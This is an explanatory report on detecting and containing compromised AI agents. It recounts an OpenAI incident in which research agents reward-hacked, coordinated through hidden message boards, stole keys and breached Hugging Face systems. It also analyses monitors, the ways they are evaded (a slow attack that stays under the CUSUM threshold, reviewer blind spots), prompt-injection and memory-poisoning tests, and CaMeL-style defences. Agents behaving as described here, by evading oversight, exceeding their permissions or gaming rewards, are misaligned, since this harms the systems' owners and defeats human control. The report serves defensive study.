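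According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or did not grasp its importance. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert had identified it. If that finding had reached the people planning the repair, they might have looked for other ways agents could exchange messages. Instead, they repaired the server and gave it back to the same kind of agents that had broken into it.

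Those agents had also learned from the earlier period. The persistent research model began training on 11 June, when the old board and the route to the internet were both available. Training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when it used forbidden methods. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to open the original, copied it and earned the reward.

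OpenAI later reviewed the logs of a training run that contributed to this model. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. Deleting the messages from the server could not remove behaviour the model had already learned.

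This explanation is plausible, but we cannot tell from the logs alone how much the training contributed. The apparently impossible tasks were still there when testing resumed. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board on harder tasks and when they had longer to reason. A model with no experience of the old board might have invented a new one for the same reasons. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks to a similar model trained without access to the board.

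Agents regained administrator rights on 19 July using a key stolen six days earlier. When agents had regained those rights on 13 July, they stole the key that the package server uses to sign login tokens. They left the key, the means to decrypt it and code for using it in a part of the server that anyone could read. OpenAI had not noticed the theft, so the key remained valid. Agents running on a different unreleased model found this material during a separate test and used it to become administrators, without needing a hidden program or a surviving account from the earlier attack.

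The second clean-up went further. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards, and shut down six programs that agents had started. During the day they blocked all ExploitGym runs, cut off the sandboxes' access to outside networks, and removed the package server from the research environment. They also began fully rebuilding the compromised systems.

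The date of containment is debatable. The reasonable date for the stolen access is 20 July, but if the danger lay in what the models had learned, containment took until 29 July, ten days after the alert. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

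Some material from the attack was still online in September, when a group of independent researchers found more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code behind a public link-shortening service. They describe the discovery in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Some of the code contained Hugging Face access keys, but Hugging Face had revoked them in July, so they no longer worked. Hugging Face recognised the code from its own investigation but had not known about this collection of links.

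## The case for faster detection and response

OpenAI and Hugging Face both recorded signs of the July intrusion well before they stopped it. Supporters of faster detection and response expect this to be normal. They argue that no set of barriers will prevent every compromise, so defenders should shorten the time they take to notice and stop one.

OpenAI wrote after the intrusion that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, likewise advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Its term "super intelligence" includes the AI agents that companies use today. The guidance also recommends building ways to block or terminate agents quickly.

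SANS, which trains security staff, reviewed the intrusion from the defenders' side and concluded that the standard playbook still works but teams have to run it much faster. It estimates that AI attackers gain extra privileges and spread between systems about 47 times as fast as people do. It suggests that companies ask whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

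Monitoring lets legitimate work continue at full speed because it doesn't block the steps it tracks. It can also catch a compromise by a route nobody foresaw, as long as the agent's behaviour changes visibly. But the company accepts that some harmful steps will run before anyone stops them. Supporters of this approach still want preventive barriers, and OpenAI and the agencies all recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible.

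### Three kinds of monitor

The monitor that needs the least computation is a fixed rule that a program applies to the logs. The invoice company could raise an alert whenever a payment goes to an account that entered the supplier file less than a week ago. A computer needs only microseconds to compare a few log entries. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) timed one simple relevance check at two microseconds per tool result. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends alerts for sudden bursts of activity and for disabled security tools.

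Decoys also work as fixed rules. A company can leave a fake password where no legitimate process would use it and treat any attempt to use it as an alarm. According to SANS, a careful human intruder may avoid such a decoy, but an agent that issues thousands of commands will trigger it within the first hour. Hugging Face's defenders said they should have had decoys, and OpenAI is now adding them to its research systems. Decoys would do little for the invoice company, since an agent that passes on a false account number doesn't look for passwords.

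A statistical monitor learns what healthy steps look like and measures how much each new step differs from them. It may use the length of the output, the tools the agent called, any errors, and a numerical summary of the text. Dubey's monitor took about 200 microseconds to score a step, and collecting the measurements took a median of 674 microseconds more. The total is under a millisecond, which is negligible in a pipeline where each step takes twelve seconds.

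The third option is a second language model that reads the agent's written reasoning and actions. It can judge what a step means. In the invoice pipeline, it might detect that the email mentions a colleague's confirmation that doesn't exist. This requires another model call at every step, which Dubey estimates can cost more than running the agent itself.

| Monitor | What it reads | Added cost per step | Main weakness |
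| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | Log entries | Microseconds | Misses anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Statistical monitor | Measurements of each step | About 0.9 milliseconds | Misses harm that looks like ordinary work |
| Second model | Reasoning, text and actions | One model call | Expensive, and can misjudge what it reads |

OpenAI's experience gives some support to reading an agent's reasoning. Its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to deceive an automatic scorer, and they wrote about these attempts very openly. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read. But reading an agent's reasoning doesn't help when someone uses the payer's stolen key from another computer, because no agent is involved. It may also fail to expose a hijacked agent that has been misled into believing the supplier has changed banks, because the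 agent's reasoning would show no intent to deceive.

Dubey tested a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of the agent drifting from its goal, but only 18% of the cases where the information the agent was reading had been corrupted. The statistical monitor caught all of the corruption cases in the same data, so a company could reasonably run both. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a current model might do much better.

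To save money, the statistical monitor can run all the time and call the second model only when it detects something unusual. In Dubey's simulation, this took only 6% as many model calls as checking every step, but it also caught only 43% as many failures. Dubey's earlier figure of 82% assumed a much more accurate second model.

### How weak evidence adds up

One unusual step is weak evidence of a compromise, but several close together are stronger evidence. Dubey's monitor keeps a running score of this evidence, using a version of the cumulative-sum test that E. S. Page published in 1954.

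At each step *t*, the monitor updates its score *S* as follows:

*S_t* = max(0, *S_(t−1)* + *x_t*)

The evidence *x_t* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of such a step's likelihood after a compromise to its likelihood in a healthy run. Steps typical of a compromise raise the score and ordinary steps lower it. The score never falls below zero, so a long healthy period can't drive it low enough to hide a later compromise. The monitor raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

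Suppose one step in ten is unusual in a healthy run, and one in two after a compromise. An unusual step is then five times as likely after a compromise, so it adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to the score. An ordinary step is only 0.5/0.9 times as likely, so it subtracts about 0.6. The average step in a healthy run lowers the score by about 0.4, so the score stays near zero. After a compromise, the average step raises it by about 0.5.

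With a threshold of 4.6, one possible run looks like this.

| Step after compromise | Type of step | Evidence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unusual | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Ordinary | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Ordinary | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Unusual | +1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Ordinary | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | Unusual | +1.6 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Ordinary | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | Unusual | +1.6 | 4.0 |
| 9 | Unusual | +1.6 | 5.6, alert |

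The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per step. Here that is 4.6/0.5, or about nine steps.

The threshold also limits false alarms. A score of *h* means that the recent steps are *e^h* times as likely after a compromise as in a healthy run, or about 100 times for *h* = 4.6. In a healthy run, the evidence counted from any given step has at most a one-in-100 chance of ever reaching that level, so false alarms average at most about one per 100 steps.

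Doubling the threshold to 9.2 doubles the delay to about 18 steps but reduces false alarms to at most about one in 10,000 steps. In the invoice pipeline, the lower threshold could produce a false alarm every twenty minutes, while the higher one would produce at most about one every 33 hours of continuous work. The higher threshold would still detect the compromise in less than four minutes. The first payment would already have gone out, but an automatic stop at that point would prevent the other three.

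These figures assume that the company has estimated the probabilities correctly and that the steps are independent, which agent steps often aren't. For example, an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool will produce a series of unusual steps even though nothing malicious is happening. Dubey's version doesn't rely on the *e^h* formula. It adds up the monitor's prediction error at each step, subtracts a fixed allowance, and sets the threshold from the highest scores in a separate set of healthy runs.

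An attacker who knows about the test can also slow down. In the example, the score rises on average only if more than about 27% of steps are unusual. An attacker who keeps the share at 20% would take unusual steps twice as often as a healthy agent, yet the score would still fall on average. Dubey's monitors had a similar weakness, catching most abrupt changes of goal but missing slow ones.

### How false alarms add up

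A monitor with a low false alarm rate per step can still flag many healthy runs, because it checks many steps in each run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the probability that a healthy 50-step run finishes without one is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The monitor therefore flags about 39% of healthy 50-step runs.

The invoice pipeline takes only ten steps per invoice, so the same monitor would wrongly flag about one invoice in ten. At 30 invoices an hour, the accounts desk would receive about three false alarms an hour. Staff who have found the last fifty alerts harmless will probably check the next one less carefully, which lengthens the reaction time.

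To flag only 1% of healthy 50-step runs, a monitor can raise a false alarm on only about one step in 5,000. Vendors and researchers therefore need to say whether a false-alarm rate is per step or per run.

In one comparison, Dubey's statistical monitor caught 54% of the failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. Simpler checks caught 96% of the failures and flagged none of the healthy runs. These checks recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the data it had received and confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in the same set, which gave them an advantage, but they also caught 93% of the failures in 120 new runs, with no false alarms.

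Such checks work only where a correct run can be defined in code, as it often can in bookkeeping. The invoice company can verify that the amount paid equals the amount on the invoice, though the check would still pass if the correct amount went to the wrong account.

### Dubey's test of fast detection and repair

Dubey's full study used 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets. The agents ran on three small open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used three software frameworks. In many runs, Dubey inserted a fault at a known step so the study could measure how quickly each monitor detected the fault. The faults included corrupted information, repeated tool failures, endless loops and changes of goal.

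One of the fastest detectors was a check that flags any tool result not in one of the tool's permitted forms. A currency converter, for instance, should return a number and a currency code. The check needs no training or threshold.

The detector flagged none of the 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted information and 44% of the loops, but none of the other kinds of fault. It flagged 218 runs in total, 215 of them within one step of the fault, so dwell time is close to zero for the faults it can recognise.

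The 54% of corrupted runs that the check missed are probably the more dangerous ones for a company facing an attacker. The check misses corruption that leaves the form of the result intact, such as a false account number with the right number of digits. Dubey acknowledges that no monitor can recognise a wrong but plausible value from the run alone, and that catching one requires an outside reference. In the invoice case, that reference was the clerk's phone call to the supplier.

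The 46% is also an average over one set of faults that Dubey chose and inserted. Random faults aren't designed to stay hidden, but an attacker who knew about the check could try different inputs until one got through, so the 46% is a poor guide to how often the check would stop such an attacker. It would catch almost nothing in the invoice fraud. The absence of false alarms should be a more reliable result, since it depends mainly on how healthy tools behave.

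Statistical monitors had trouble even without an attacker. When Dubey calibrated one on agents using a Qwen model and then applied it to agents using a Llama model, the monitor did no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agents restored most of its accuracy. A company that replaces the model behind its agents would have to collect new healthy runs to recalibrate its monitor, and might be poorly protected in the meantime.

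Dubey also tried the monitor on 1,882 runs that other researchers had collected. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, it caught only about 5% of the failures, because most of them ended too soon. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught none of those. Only 7% continued for nine steps or more, and it caught about half of these. A method that needs nine steps is therefore of little use if the harm usually comes in the first three.

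Dubey then tried to automatically repair 55 runs with wrong answers, all of which the totals and required-calls checks had caught. Each run restarted from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, with a message naming the check it had failed. This recovered 45% of the runs, compared with 16% when the agent tried again without a message. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

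Telling the agent which check had failed worked at least as well as giving it more specific findings, which often included the right total. Across all 120 runs in this experiment, repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without breaking any run that had been correct. It added about one model call per run.

These repairs dealt mostly with unintentional mistakes, such as faulty arithmetic. They did not cover the corrupted results caught by the tool-result check, so the 46% and the 45% can't be combined into one success rate. Dubey's system escalates those results without trying to repair them. When a tool is broken, a second try returns the same bad answer. Retrying after a prompt injection has a similar problem, because the reader would open the same email again.

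### From the alert to the stop

A fast monitor achieves little if no one acts promptly on its alert, as happened at OpenAI in June. OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

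This means staff need to confirm that nothing is wrong before they let a run continue, instead of confirming a problem before they stop it.

If each step takes the full half hour, the agents keep working for an hour, long enough for the invoice pipeline to process 30 invoices. On 19 July, however, an hour would have been short enough to protect the 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage.

The rule might have made no difference on 27 June, because staff had traced the network scan to a cybersecurity test and could have classed the alert as false. OpenAI is therefore also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including the unauthorised coordination between agents that responders saw in June. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise companies to define severity levels in advance and run response drills.

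OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically end a test if nobody answers a page within a short time. Another tool would let responders stop every run of a given type at once. On 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the test runs until five and a half hours after the alert.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The page would have come by early on 10 July, when the agents had already had internet access for up to two days. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this judgment after it knew which behaviour had mattered, and it gives no false-alarm rate. It had launched tens of thousands of agents that month. If the monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, 20,000 runs would produce 20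 false alarms, and the security team would have to pick out the real one from among them.

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert on attackers who use AI agents. The agency had responded to numerous such incidents in federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure. It found that these attackers use familiar methods and look for familiar weaknesses, but work faster and attack more targets. The next day, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step programme that aims to help organisations "respond faster" (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

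CISA asks organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. It also advises them to keep logs on a separate system where an intruder can't alter them, and to practise collecting evidence quickly. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, summed up this advice in more general terms as a call for "advance authorization".

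A clerk at the invoice company with standing permission to hold payments could have done so at 09:35 and phoned the supplier afterwards. That would have prevented the last two payments, just as an automatic stop would have.

Testing the action matters too. If the company has never tried to revoke the payer's key, it may discover during the fraud that only one administrator knows how, or that payroll uses the same key. SANS recommends that companies practice replacing every credential they have and time how long it takes.

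CISA's November alert is about outsiders who use agents to attack. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is about an organisation's own agents, but it defines a control incident as one in which the agent acted without instructions from its operator or an attacker. That definition includes overreach, as at OpenAI, but excludes prompt injection. A company with a hijacked invoice agent could use parts of both documents, though neither is mainly about this case. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as malfunctions, and lists updating the general incident-response guide as future work.

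### When an automatic stop is worth it

A computer can halt a pipeline within a second of an alert, faster than any person could, but it will also halt the pipeline after every false alarm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the alerts are right and how much disruption a stop causes.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that stopping would prevent if the alert is real, and *C* the loss from stopping healthy work. Stopping is worthwhile on average when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

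Suppose that a stop costs the invoice company $200 in staff time and late payments, and would prevent a loss of $50,000. The company should then stop whenever an alert has more than about a 0.4% chance of being real, or one in 250. Automatic stops can therefore be worthwhile even when most alerts are false, but compromises are so rare that fewer than one in 250 alerts may be real, even with a fairly good monitor.

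If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and the company's monitors perform as they did in Dubey's tests, the statistical monitor will catch 54 of the 100 fraudulent invoices in every 100,000. It will also flag about 17,000 legitimate ones. Only about one alert in 315 will be real, which is just below the level at which stopping the pipeline is worthwhile. The pipeline would also halt about five times an hour, and if each halt took half an hour to clear, it would hardly run at all.

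The tool-result check raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.16%. Even at the top of that range, the check would wrongly stop only about 160 of the 100,000 invoices. If the frauds resembled Dubey's corrupted results, it would catch 46 of them. More than one stop in five would then be justified, so the company could safely automate the stop.

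The answer changes if fraud is rarer. If one invoice in 100,000 is fraudulent and the pessimistic false-alarm rate stays the same, only about one stop in 350 would be justified. To support automatic stops, the company would then need evidence from many more healthy runs or a less disruptive way to stop.

A cheaper stop is often possible. The company could automatically hold outgoing payments for half an hour while the reader, checker and bookkeeper keep running. Suppliers would barely notice, and the cost of a false alarm might fall from $200 to a few dollars. The company could then act automatically on much weaker evidence.

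Stopping is more dangerous when the work can't safely pause. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records duplicated and others missing. Automatic stops also let outsiders disrupt the work. If suspicious emails halt the invoice pipeline, someone can keep it halted by sending one every half hour, without gaining control of an agent.

Runaway loops are one of the easier cases to stop automatically. Dubey added an automatic cut-off to agents that were stuck repeating the same actions, and in all five test runs it ended the loop after 10 steps instead of 30. No one had to judge whether the agent was hostile, and stopping it interrupted no useful work.

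## The case for checking actions before they run

The invoice company's first payment went out at 09:02, the same minute as the first recorded signal. If the bank can't recall the money, even an immediate alert comes too late. Supporters of pre-action checks therefore want approval before any action that is hard or impossible to undo, such as sending money, deleting data or disclosing a secret.

McDaniel argues in *AI Agent Threat Response* (2026) that an alert about a misused credential may arrive only after an agent has used it, which is "far too late" at machine speed. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tools for finding exposed credentials.

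*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes how such a check works. Before running a tool call, the agent's software sends it to a separate program, which allows or denies it. If that program is unavailable, the software refuses the call. The check runs outside the agent's language model, so an email that deceives the payer doesn't change the rules. Uchibeke founded APort, a company that develops this kind of check.

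### Comparing each action with the authorised task

Uchibeke's design gives each agent a "passport", a signed file that lists the actions the agent may take and their limits. The payer's passport at the invoice company could allow only payments of up to $60,000 to accounts in the supplier file.

Those rules wouldn't stop the fraud, because the false account is already in the supplier file when the payer acts. The company needs a check five steps earlier that stops any agent from changing a supplier's bank details until a clerk has phoned the supplier. The bookkeeper would then propose the change at 09:01, and the software would hold it. The reader would still be compromised, and nobody would know until the clerk made the call, but no money would have gone to the false account.

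A fixed list suits a pipeline that does the same job all day. It works less well for a general assistant, because sending money is right when the user asks for a refund and theft when the user asks for an inbox summary. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new policy for each request before the agent reads any outside content. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoice list first, names Acme as the payee, and requires the amount to match the list. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against the policy.

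The team, most of whom work at Google, assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, the policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, while a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. On Toolathlon, which has much longer tasks, the policies ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the simple list ruled out 32%. The Toolathlon attacks were harder to rule out because they used tools that the task required.

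### Asking a second model to review tool calls

Some actions are too varied to check with rules. A coding agent may run thousands of different commands, and whether one is acceptable often depends on what the user meant. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used coding agents, can therefore send risky commands to a second model for review.

Codex works in a sandbox, and its auto-review mode examines only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

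Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. A quick filter, tuned to block too much, gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the reviewing model reasons about the action before deciding. Adding the second stage reduced the share of wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

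Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. A hidden instruction in an email therefore can't reach the reviewer. In the invoice pipeline, this reviewer would receive an instruction to pay approved invoices and a call to pay a certain account. Neither would show whether the account number came from the company's records or from the email, so the reviewer might well approve the payment. A reviewer that also read the email could detect the discrepancy, but a hidden instruction in the email could then mislead it too.

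The published miss rates vary widely with the test.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
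| Codex auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17% is probably the most relevant figure for overreach because it comes from real sessions. It represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

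Ambiguous instructions can make the result much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how risky and far-reaching the actions were. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 20% of the legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the reviewer, since Claude Code doesn't review edits inside the project folder. Auto mode still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that should have reached the reviewer. The test used deliberately difficult cases, so the 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

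Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison of both products that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. Auto-review reduced successful prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% of attempts to 5.8%. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Only 0.09% had succeeded without auto mode, so the Claude result is due more to the models' own resistance than to the reviewer.

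The July tests ran without auto-review. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. That supports using a reviewer, but OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have blocked.

Flagging most of the dangerous actions might not have been enough. Codex interrupts an agent after three denials in a row, according to OpenAI's documentation. If a reviewer had a 90% chance of catching each dangerous attempt, independently of the others, an agent would still have about a 27% chance of getting at least one of its first three attempts through. The agents in the July attack shared what worked, so one success could have helped many of them. But stopping even some of the agents early would have given responders a clear signal.

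### Keeping untrusted content from choosing actions

A reviewer judges an action after a model has chosen it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps hostile text from influencing the choice in the first place. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work. For the invoice company, it would run as follows:

1. A planning model reads the company's instruction to pay invoices that match a purchase order. It never reads an email. It writes a short program that opens the email, extracts the details, finds the order, compares the two and pays.
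2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the details, it calls a second model that has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an amount.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with the company's security policy.

A hidden instruction could still make the second model return a false account number, but it couldn't change the supplier file, because the program has no step that does that. The policy would have to catch the false number when the payment is made. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if the recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source.

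Applied strictly, that rule would block every payment whose amount came from an emailed invoice. The company would have to take the amount and the account from its own records, and use the email only to find the right purchase order. Genuine changes to bank details would need a separate process in which a person confirms them.

Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before any tool runs. Their software maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as paying before comparing the invoice with the order. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which tries again. This prevents some tasks from failing halfway, but the map simplifies loops, which can make the software reject safe programs.

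CaMeL protects a single agent, and the protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had three CaMeL agents summarise job applicants' records and send the summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent copied the summary and the planted instruction into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The payer would be exposed in the same way if the other agents copied text from the supplier's email into its instructions.

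Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains the output of a tool. The team ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for almost all the successes without CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although stronger attacks might have.

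These designs make agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. If a supplier's invoice covered two purchase orders and the program was written to handle only one, the pipeline couldn't add another search.

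*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced task completion even more on a set of newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut the attacks' success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. A company might accept CaMeL's lower completion rate for routine payments, whose steps it knows in advance, but not for open-ended research.

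### When the approving agent is compromised

The invoice pipeline already has a checker, but the checker is also an agent and can fail. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* tested whether a separate authorisation step still prevents harm when the approving agent is compromised.

The researchers built a chain of four agents. A Supervisor passes on each task, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator reviews the request, and an Executor makes changes to a database of 1,000 email records. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times each, for 180 trials per condition.

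The simulated memory-poisoning attack replaced the Validator with a routine that put a forged approval into the agents' shared memory. The Judgment Bypass Rate measured the share of attacked unsafe trials in which the attack skipped or overrode the Validator's real review. The rate was 100% by design, since no real review took place.

The Executor carried out all 72 unsafe trials when there was no authorisation step. Adding the step blocked all of them and still let the Executor complete every safe trial, even though the approving agent was just as compromised as before.

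The authorisation step had two parts: a signed, single-use token that tied an approval to a particular task, and a separate program that checked the proposed action against a policy without relying on the Validator. The researchers tested each part alone and both together, with 60 trials per condition. The policy program alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none.

The token failed because the simulated attacker had the signing key and could produce valid signatures. A signature proves that someone with the key approved an action, but not that the action is allowed. Tokens might still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, but the study didn't test this. At the invoice company, the payer therefore shouldn't treat the checker's approval as sufficient, even if the checker signs it.

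The perfect result is less impressive because the policy contained the same labels that the researchers used to grade the trials. They got the same result with a policy written without those labels, but the same team wrote that policy and it happened to agree with every label. The study is good evidence that a correct policy can withstand a compromised reviewer, but not that a company can write a correct policy.

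A second attack disrupted work without causing any unsafe action. The researchers planted a forged approval in a document, which led the Validator to reject 49% of the safe tasks. The authorisation step couldn't restore those tasks because it can only block actions. When another model removed such claims before the Validator read them, wrongful rejections fell to 7%. The Validator then approved about three of the 72 unsafe trials, and the policy program stopped them all.

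### Delay and approval fatigue

Checks that use fixed rules add very little delay. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per check, excluding network travel time. Ten such checks would add about half a second to an invoice that takes two minutes to process. Checking with a second model takes longer, but Codex sends only about 7% of actions to one.

People are much slower, and a pipeline that processes 30 invoices an hour can't wait forty minutes for a clerk to check each one. The company can instead require human approval only for changes of bank details. If one invoice in 200 contained such a change, a clerk would have to make a call about every seven hours, and the pipeline could keep processing other suppliers' invoices in the meantime.

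Frequent requests also make people careless. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

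Anthropic benefits when customers let Claude Code run for longer without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and people guarding their own company's money might do better. But the artificial setting doesn't easily explain why the testers became less careful as a session went on.

How often the software requests approval, and for what, may matter as much as who reviews the requests. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of plans. A clerk who sees one proposed change of bank details a day is likely to examine it more closely than one who approves every ledger entry. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

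### Policies that nobody can write in full

A pre-action check is only as good as its policy. Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, while none of 879 succeeded under a restrictive policy that allowed no capabilities and set a spending limit of $0. The contest confirms that software can enforce a ban on an agent that has been deceived, but the invoice company could not use such a restrictive policy because its agent has to make payments.

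One reply is that a model can write some of the policies, so people needn't write them all. When Tiffany and colleagues had a model write the policies, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without restrictions. Some of the failures had trivial causes. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury".

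Vague requests are the more serious problem. If a manager tells an assistant to "sort out the supplier accounts", a policy that permits all the reasonable ways of doing so will also permit harmful ones. *Progent* (2025) narrows the policy as the work proceeds, using a model that updates it after each tool result. But those results may include hostile text that lets an attacker influence the policy. *Sapien* avoids this by writing the policy before the agent reads anything, except when the user explicitly asks the agent to follow instructions in a document.

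### Harm from permitted steps

An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that are each within the rules. A limit of $10,000 per payment doesn't prevent ten payments of $9,000. Uchibeke acknowledges that the passport system checks each call separately, and plans to add running totals.

*Sapien* goes further by tracking earlier steps, and *CaMeLoT* examines the complete plan. But both work within a single task. The four fraudulent payments belonged to four invoices, so a policy written separately for each invoice could not have flagged any of them. The company would need a rule that covers all its invoices, such as a daily limit on payments to any account less than a week old.

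A check inside the pipeline also doesn't stop payment orders that a thief sends with a company's stolen key. The bank would have to check those orders, for example by phoning the company before paying a new account.

Even McDaniel, who puts prevention first, also wants monitors, because they can recognise a dangerous combination of legitimate actions. An agent may have good reason to open a settings file and to contact a website. If it takes a password from the file and then sends a web request, a monitor that follows the whole sequence can raise an alert, though perhaps only after the password has been sent.

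## The case for assuming compromise and limiting its reach

Monitors miss some compromises, and pre-action checks approve some harmful actions. Supporters of a third approach therefore assume that one of the agents will be compromised sooner or later, and try to ensure that it can do little damage and can't pass the compromise on.

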